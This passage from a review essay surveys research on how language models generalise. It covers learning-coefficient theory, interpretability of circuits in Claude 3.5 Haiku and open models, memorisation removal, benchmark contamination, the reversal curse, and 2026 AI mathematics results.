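and λ is the local learning coefficient. If a model has one parameter w and its loss is w², the settings within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly and λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low λ thus means that many settings work equally well, which is one way of being simple.

For Bayesian learning from n examples, the theory shows that the most probable solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

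n × loss + λ log n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 20. Bayesian inference favours the simpler solution up to about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one after that. Learning can therefore move in stages from simple solutions to more complex and accurate ones. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so experiments are needed to test whether networks behave this way.

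In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where λ briefly stopped changing, and only then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

| Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
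| 0–900 | Predictions match the frequencies of pairs of tokens |
| 900–6,500 | The model uses word positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that copy the previous token form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Four of the five stages matched recognisable changes, which suggests that λ tracks something real about the model's development. But λ fell during the third stage, and the usual theory, in which learning moves towards more complex solutions, does not explain this. Hoogland and colleagues present the model as a case study and leave open whether changes in λ cause the changes in structure.

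In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory to find the tokens most closely connected with the induction circuit, then changed those tokens' weight in the training loss. When the tokens had zero weight, induction heads almost never formed. When they had four times the usual weight, the heads formed earlier, and there were often three instead of one or two.

In a second experiment, transformers had to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every sequence like "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Most networks learned to count, and on average they judged only 31% of the omitted sequences correctly.

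Wang and Murfet then added sequences for which both rules give the same answer, but which their measurements linked to a higher λ for one of the rules. After training with sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets, all 100 networks learned to count. Another set of additions, intended to raise λ for counting, lowered it for nesting instead, but still raised average accuracy on the omitted sequences to 50%. The theory helped them choose effective data but didn't fully predict its effect. The experiment also shows that examples can influence which rule a network learns even when they fit both rules.

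### From toy tasks to language

Larger language models seem to learn in the same order as small networks. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that models of several designs and sizes all first reproduce the frequencies of single words and then rely on longer sequences, though the timing differs between models. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers trained on an artificial grammar begin with the statistics of three-token sequences and then learn the grammar's deeper rules in separate stages.

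The long delay in grokking is less general. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, but also found ways to remove it from arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues removed it by giving each number a short binary code instead of its own symbol, which made the arithmetic table harder to memorise.

Varma and colleagues expect no single sharp transition in language modelling, because spelling, grammar and arithmetic require different circuits, which networks learn at different speeds. This fits what Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia models, which memorised passages while they were still learning basic grammar.

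A complete explanation is also much easier to check for a toy task. Nanda and colleagues could compare their algorithm with the network's output on all 12,769 pairs, but no one can list every sentence and its correct continuation. They also needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network that does a single task, and they expect larger models to require automated methods.

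## What has been found inside large models, and how far it explains their generalisation

In a large language model, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't work out a circuit by labelling neurons one at a time. A likely reason is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, the space of all possible combinations of neuron values. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions but can also hold three directions 120° apart. An active concept then scores 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so the network can tell the three apart as long as only one is active. A network with thousands of neurons can use far more directions, because most concepts are absent from most texts.

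A feature is a direction that corresponds to a recognisable property. Most of what researchers know about circuits in large models depends on methods for finding features and tracing how they affect one another.

### Finding features and tracing their effects

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features. It rewrites each list of a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few features, and its training penalises both inaccurate sums and sums with many terms. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. To test whether the feature affected the model's behaviour, researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude then replied that it was the bridge.

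A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, so its features can take the place of the layer's neurons. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used one with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed the method on a smaller model with 18 layers. It has three steps:

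1. Replace the neurons with the transcoder's features. Keep the model's own attention patterns for the prompt, and add corrections wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's.
2. Work back from the output token to find which features strengthened or weakened which others. The result is an attribution graph, which researchers simplify by deleting weak connections and grouping related features by hand.
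3. Suppress or exchange groups of features in the original model, and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from Claude itself.

### How stored pieces serve new questions

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could identify the state first and then the capital. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A sentence memorised as a whole would have no separate part for Texas to replace. However, the graph contained direct connections from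 Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two steps.

Combining facts in this way saves a lot of memory. Suppose a model has to answer ten questions about the home state of each of 1,000 American cities. Storing every answer separately takes 10,000 associations, but storing each city's state and ten facts about each of the 50 states takes 1,500. The second method also lets the model give answers that no training document contains. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a small town except that it is in Texas can still name the capital of the town's state.

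Features that work in several languages have a similar advantage. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for opposites and for small size led to features for large size, and separate features for the language determined which word the model produced. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in all three languages, though they had to use six times the usual activation. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs.

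Knowledge from English text can therefore help a model answer a question in French to the extent that it uses the same features for both languages. Translations of the same paragraph shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages had different alphabets. English still has an advantage, because the shared features connect more directly to English output words.

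Another circuit affects whether the model answers at all. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a person. Features that promote this kind of reply are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress these default features. Activating the suppressing features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, apparently at random. The default also works for names that never occurred in training, because it doesn't depend on a list of unfamiliar names.

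The circuit fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. For example, Claude credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Strongly suppressing the features for familiar names made Claude decline to answer instead. The account is incomplete, though, because activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

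A model can also represent a word before writing it, and that representation can shape the words that lead up to it. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers inserted features for a different final word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

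### Two accounts of arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of whether models learn rules, because researchers know the correct rule and can produce any number of new problems. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a stored entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. There are only 100 combinations of last digits, so a small table can give the last digit of a sum of any size. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

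The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, and the entry helped the model predict the publication year, 1995. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied the four basic operations in four open models. To find which components matter, they replaced each component's activations in turn with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for nearly correct behaviour. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result between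 150 and 180.

Each of these patterns is a weak clue, but several together can identify an answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results from 140 to 160. The only result that all three boost is 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems that pattern applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy fell no further partly because other neurons still boosted the right answer.

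Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more unified method in three models of similar size. These models represent a number a by its size and by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle with T = 10 represents a number's last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position on it. The other terms distinguish them. Together, the line and the circles form a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these representations, much as the small networks trained on modular addition do.

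To test this, they gave the model a problem with a different first number and then inserted the helix for the original number. This restored the original answer's score 86% as much as inserting the model's full activations did, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. In GPT-J, they also found that attention heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

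| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J |
| Problems | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Mainly addition of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Proposed method | Many separate rules, each adding a little support for some answers | Rotation of numbers represented on a helix |
| Main measure of success | The circuit reproduces 96% of the model's performance | Wave formulas for the main neurons reproduce about 75% of their performance |
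| Still unexplained | Neurons with no recognisable pattern | How the model combines two helices into one |

The 96% means that the selected components are sufficient, but they could in principle carry out many different methods. The 75% means that waves describe most of the input to the important neurons. Neither figure is the share of correct answers that the proposed method explains.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but its response is also a wave with a period of 10. A preference for results between 150 and 180 could come from a wave with a longer period and the term for size. Researchers still dispute whether these pieces form a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark's strongest evidence for one is that, in some layers, the nine terms of the helix for the sum described the activations better than a standard statistical summary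 with 27 terms. But they could not find the multiplication of cosines and sines that their proposed method, rotation, needs. The helix also did worse than a comparable statistical summary in three of five other tasks. They accept that rotation may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes to detect waves in Llama's activations during ordinary addition, and found them mainly at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The same probes found similar patterns when the model worked with hours, months and weekdays. A model that counted months on a circle of twelve would need a wave with period 12, so Llama appears to reuse its decimal addition even for quantities that repeat.

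Both accounts also explain why the answers can be wrong. Many graded signals support different answers, and the correct one must get the most support. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer less total support. *Close enough?* (2026) gives a related explanation for errors in ten-digit addition, where wrong digits are often off by one. A model may represent a carry as a continuous quantity, and a little noise can push it over the boundary between two digits. A pocket calculator avoids this because its circuits reset every signal to exactly 0 or 1.

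### Removing what few examples use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorised text from general abilities without identifying any circuits. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in some direction. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and 0 for the other 9,999 examples has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1. Low average curvature should therefore mark directions that matter for only a few examples.

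The researchers estimated average curvature in OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They divided some of the weights in three layers into components and ranked these by curvature. They kept the top components, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
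| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while the loss on other text rose by about 0.18 nats per token. The method also worked on an image classifier trained with random labels for 10% of its images, so the researchers knew exactly what it had memorised. After the change, the classifier repeated the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 82%, and gave the true label for two thirds of them. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%.

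The results for language fit the idea that logical reasoning depends on parts of a model that many tasks use, and recitation on parts that few tasks use. They also show that a narrowly used part does not always store something memorised. In one problem about sheep, the altered model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need precise components that few other tasks use. The second explanation would fit Claude's entry for 6 and 9, which applies to a vast number of sums but is of no use in most sentences. The altered model also lost factual knowledge unevenly. Its accuracy on the rarest type of fact, a company's chief executive, fell by 78%, while its accuracy on the most common types hardly changed.

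Removing rarely used components therefore separates common operations from rare ones, which only partly separates rules from memorised examples. The researchers also needed examples of memorised text to choose which layers to change, but not to calculate the curvature.

### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The published examples are successes and may not be typical. Each graph explains only one output token, whereas current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and more capable models may have circuits that it lacks.

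The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why an attention head drew information from one word and not another. This matters in the example about opposites, where part of the circuit works by changing which words the heads draw information from.

The explanation may also lack faithfulness, meaning that it doesn't match the steps the model actually takes, because the replacement model could reach the same answer by different steps. Interventions reduce this doubt but don't remove it. Lindsey and colleagues' procedure holds the earlier layers fixed, so some of the predicted effects in those layers are bound to appear. They regard changes in the model's final output as better evidence. But many of these changes required activations far above their normal level, and a feature that changes the answer at six times its usual strength may otherwise have little effect.

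Even a complete and faithful circuit for every answer would show only how a finished model generalises, not why training produced those circuits instead of others that fit the training text equally well. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) addresses this question for numbers. In its experiments, networks learned addition from scratch, with numbers divided into tokens in different ways. When a number took up several tokens, the network had to calculate each part of the sum modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations. When a number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the training algorithm affected which representation emerged. Pretrained language models all represented numbers with waves, but whether a linear classifier could separate the numbers depended on the data, the network design, how the numbers were tokenised and the training algorithm.

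Nikankin and colleagues studied saved versions of Pythia 6.9B to find out how its arithmetic developed during training. The model's rules for arithmetic accumulated gradually from the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, and the researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method. This differs from grokking, where a rule replaces memorised answers. The study doesn't show why training produced those particular rules.

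A theorem suggests one reason why reused circuits should generalise. Gan and colleagues describe a compression bound, which Zakerinia and colleagues proved in 2025, for a learner that faces n related tasks with m examples each. Apart from a small term, it limits the average generalisation gap to

√[(bits for the shared part + bits for all the task-specific parts) × log 2 / 2mn].

If a learner has 100 tasks with 10,000 examples each, and a separate solution to each task takes 10,000 bits, the solutions take a million bits for a million examples. As in the earlier bound, this allows a gap of 59 percentage points. If 9,000 of those bits are the same for every task, the learner needs to store them only once, so the total falls to 109,000 bits and the bound to 19 points. Features that work across languages or kinds of sum would shorten the description in this way. Like the other compression bounds,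 the theorem doesn't explain why training finds a short description.

### Can good answers hide poor organisation?

Reuse may be less common than the best examples suggest. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores the same concept several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with one another. The paper compares the result to code in which a programmer has copied and pasted the same lines instead of writing one function and reusing it.

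Their main evidence comes from two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so researchers can display each neuron's activity as an image. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved one network over many generations by choosing pictures they liked. Researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. In the evolved network, the left and right sides of the skull share most of the computation, and changing a single weight may alter the height of the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture.

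Kumar and colleagues see signs of the same problem in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed when the list contained words instead. Kumar and colleagues also cite the bag of heuristics and similar local rules that other researchers found in Othello-GPT.

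The comparison of skulls is limited as evidence about generalisation because the trained network saw every pixel during training, so there were no new inputs on which it could fail. The experiment also used only one picture per network. It does show how differently two networks with the same output respond to changes in their weights, which may affect how easily they learn something else. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might discover their common symmetry, and that GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's counting mistake. But they point out that GPT-4 might only have learned more separate rules that cover more cases.

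Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features across languages, and some of the same features for sums and journal references, which is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues consider the amount of sharing they found a lower bound, because their method can split one mechanism into several features. But in the same model, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin partly duplicates the route through Texas. Freeborn expects such fragmentary mechanisms but still counts them as a degree of understanding.

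Ordinary tests can't show how fractured a model is. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the formal point that two representations can agree on everything anyone observes and still respond differently to interventions. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to influence how representations are organised by adding a term to the training loss that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. It uses grokking of modular arithmetic as a test, on the grounds that a network that solves every held-out problem has probably formed good representations. Solving held-out problems is better evidence of this than copying a picture, but the Clock and the Pizza show that networks can reach perfect accuracy by different internal methods.

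Kumar and colleagues expect fractures to do the most harm where training data are sparse. If a model has learned addition separately for each familiar context, it has no general procedure to apply in an unfamiliar one.

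## How far models reach beyond their training data

An input can be new to a model in different ways. The sum 4,817 + 2,956 may not appear in the training text, but thousands of similar sums do, so it would be a new example of a familiar kind. A sonnet about tax law in which every line begins with a chemical element is a new combination of familiar parts. An open research problem may need a method that no text describes, which would make it a new kind of problem.

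A model can generalise in one way and fail in another. The small networks that learned modular addition solved pairs they had never seen, but they could not have solved a word problem. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately did badly at predicting forces. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution. Researchers know exactly which inputs those are for a small network, but they usually have to guess for a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text.

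### Test questions that leak into the training text

Many standard tests for language models are public, and copies, translations and worked solutions appear on websites that developers later use as training text. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make a question look more novel than it is. A problem may need an unusual combination of ideas, but if the training text includes a forum discussion of a reworded version, the model only has to recognise a familiar problem. Deleting exact copies from the training text does not remove these reworded versions.

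Suppose 20% of a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and the model answers 95% of those correctly but 50% of the others. Its score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%, and nobody can tell from the score alone that its accuracy on new questions is 50%.

M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions, and for 13.8% of them the results contained the correct answer and a substantial part of the question's wording. A question can be online without being in a model's training data, so they also hid one wrong option from each question and asked six models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time. Some of these matches may be good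 guesses, for example when the options are evenly spaced numbers.

In a further test, GPT-4o rewrote about 100 questions so that they described their main subject instead of naming it. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points, while GPT-4o's did not fall. Indirect descriptions can also make a question harder, so memorised wording may explain only part of the drop.

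### Likely answers and common tasks

Some tasks, such as decoding a cipher, have one correct answer, however often people write it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better on such tasks when the answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common on the web. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text will still rely on the probabilities of text when people use it for something else. Their results for GPT-4 fit the prediction.

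| Task | Condition | Accuracy | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common version | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
| Encoding in a simple cipher | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence by moving each letter back through the alphabet. It succeeded when the shift was 13 places, which appears on the web over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. When the shift was 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is fluent English, as one would expect if the model decoded the letters poorly and filled the gaps with likely text.

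A year later, the same researchers tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The difference returned when the tasks were harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i". Accuracy also still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Reasoning in steps therefore helped the model with rare versions of familiar tasks but did not remove its bias towards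 likely text.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. A model that learns "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, though a person could. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. Given a description, the model supplied the correct name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training. If the name had come first, it almost never did, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Paraphrases, larger datasets and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

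Training on "A is B" rewards the model for a high P(B | A), the probability of B after A. The reverse question depends on P(A | B). In a single consistent probability distribution, Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

If a language model kept its probabilities consistent, learning that B is likely after A would also raise the probability of A after B. But gradient descent changes only the parameters that help to predict the next token, and nothing forces the network to be consistent in this way.

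GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in its training data. Well-known facts usually occur in both orders, so the asymmetry mostly affects rare ones.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved results on reversed questions. In four tests in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), ordinary training still led to almost no correct reversals. When the training also hid parts of each sentence and required the model to restore them, accuracy rose, reaching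 45% for facts about invented celebrities. It stayed at zero if the training never hid the name that came first in the sentence. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts, so this method seems to make a model store them as two separate facts instead of one.

All these failures concern facts stored in the model's parameters. Models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared supplying the same information in the prompt and through fine-tuning. They used invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that models could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Models generally drew more kinds of inference, including reversals and simple deductions, from facts in the prompt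 than from facts learned in fine-tuning. However, fine-tuned models managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. The researchers also had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation.

One likely reason is that attention can use both names in a prompt at once, along with whatever general procedures the model learned in pretraining. A fact stored in the parameters is available only if something in the question activates it. A model that can reverse statements in general can therefore still fail to reverse facts stored in its parameters.

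### Reasoning steps outside the training distribution

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether writing out intermediate steps helps a model with unfamiliar problems. They trained networks from scratch on short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD became NOPQ. Another rotated the string, so ABCD might become BCDA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the network had to write the intermediate string before the final one.

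The networks were almost always right on new strings when the sequence of operations was familiar, but almost always wrong on unfamiliar sequences, even if they had been trained on both operations in other sequences. They also failed when the strings were slightly longer or shorter than in training. A few examples of the new type were enough to restore their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes fragile outside them.

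The experiment's main network had only four layers and represented each token with 32 numbers, so it had well under a million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It was also trained only on letter strings and a few combinations of operations, while the web contains many procedures combined in different ways. The experiment shows that writing out steps isn't enough by itself to enable a network to recombine them. It doesn't rule out that large models can learn to do so, and o1-preview's results on rare versions of tasks suggest that they can.

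### New mathematics in 2026

If a mathematical problem really is open, there is no published solution for a model to memorise. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found answers already online.

In early 2026, eleven mathematicians avoided this problem by setting ten questions from their own unpublished work, under the name First Proof. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, an unreleased OpenAI model that was still in training probably solved at least five. A researcher quoted in OpenAI's *first proof submissions* says the model could solve two at first and at least three more as training continued.

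A larger result followed in September, when OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. These questions also matter for measuring how far a model reached beyond its training data, because a model with access to unpublished work may need a smaller step to complete it.

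On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer add in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checkable proofs accompany 42% of them. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%.

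One October manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. A computer-checked proof of the full hypothesis followed in November, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Leech and colleagues note that the October manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

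Another manuscript contains the model's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that this is true for solutions in whole numbers. They had hoped to extend the result to fractions by finding a certain type of formula that defines the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody found one. The model's proof does not need such a formula.

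These results go far beyond new examples of a familiar kind. They may count as new combinations or as something more, depending on what one regards as a part. Any formal proof is a combination of permitted steps, and much human mathematics consists of joining known methods. The zeta function result shows that recombination can solve problems that experts could not, so describing a model as recombining what it has learned does not set a clear limit on what it can do.

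### What search, reinforcement learning and checking add

Pretraining alone did not produce these proofs. A model that rarely finds a solution can still succeed if it makes many attempts and something picks out the correct one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one in 300 attempts. A proof checker can then find the correct proof among hundreds of failures. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts won't help. Search and checking make better use of what a model can already produce, while further training can change its chance of success on each attempt.

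Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning helps models reach beyond their training data. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that training mostly made existing solutions easier to find. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and found that it could solve some tasks that the original model failed on every attempt.

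Neither result is easy to apply to the October manuscripts. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro. This rules out a search by thousands of agents in the typical case, but a model can try and reject many ideas in three hours. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much came from pretraining, later training or trial and error. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure and may have taken much more computation.

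### Easy questions, asked many times

One success is enough for an open problem, but many other uses require a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in names, layout or other details, so each is a new example of a familiar kind.

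The researchers collected six answers to every question from each model. They used these to estimate the model's probability of being right on a single try, and of being right on 16 tries in a row, four for each question in a family.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
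| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 86% on the stricter measure. If their errors fell at random, a model right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right in only 61% of families. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

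A model that failed one question in a family usually answered the other three correctly. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but rarely failed the others. This pattern fits better with the separate, locally reliable mechanisms that interpretability researchers have found, and is hard to explain if a model either has a general skill or lacks it.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved errors in reading images, so the test does not mainly measure reasoning. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less before answering, its score for all 16 tries fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. Extra reasoning can correct a calculation error, but it helps less if the model has misread the image.

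In 8% of wrong answers, the models either responded to a more familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, they gave the standard solution to a riddle in which one condition had changed. This resembles the preference for likely text that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests that a memorised riddle may distort only the answers to questions that sound like it.

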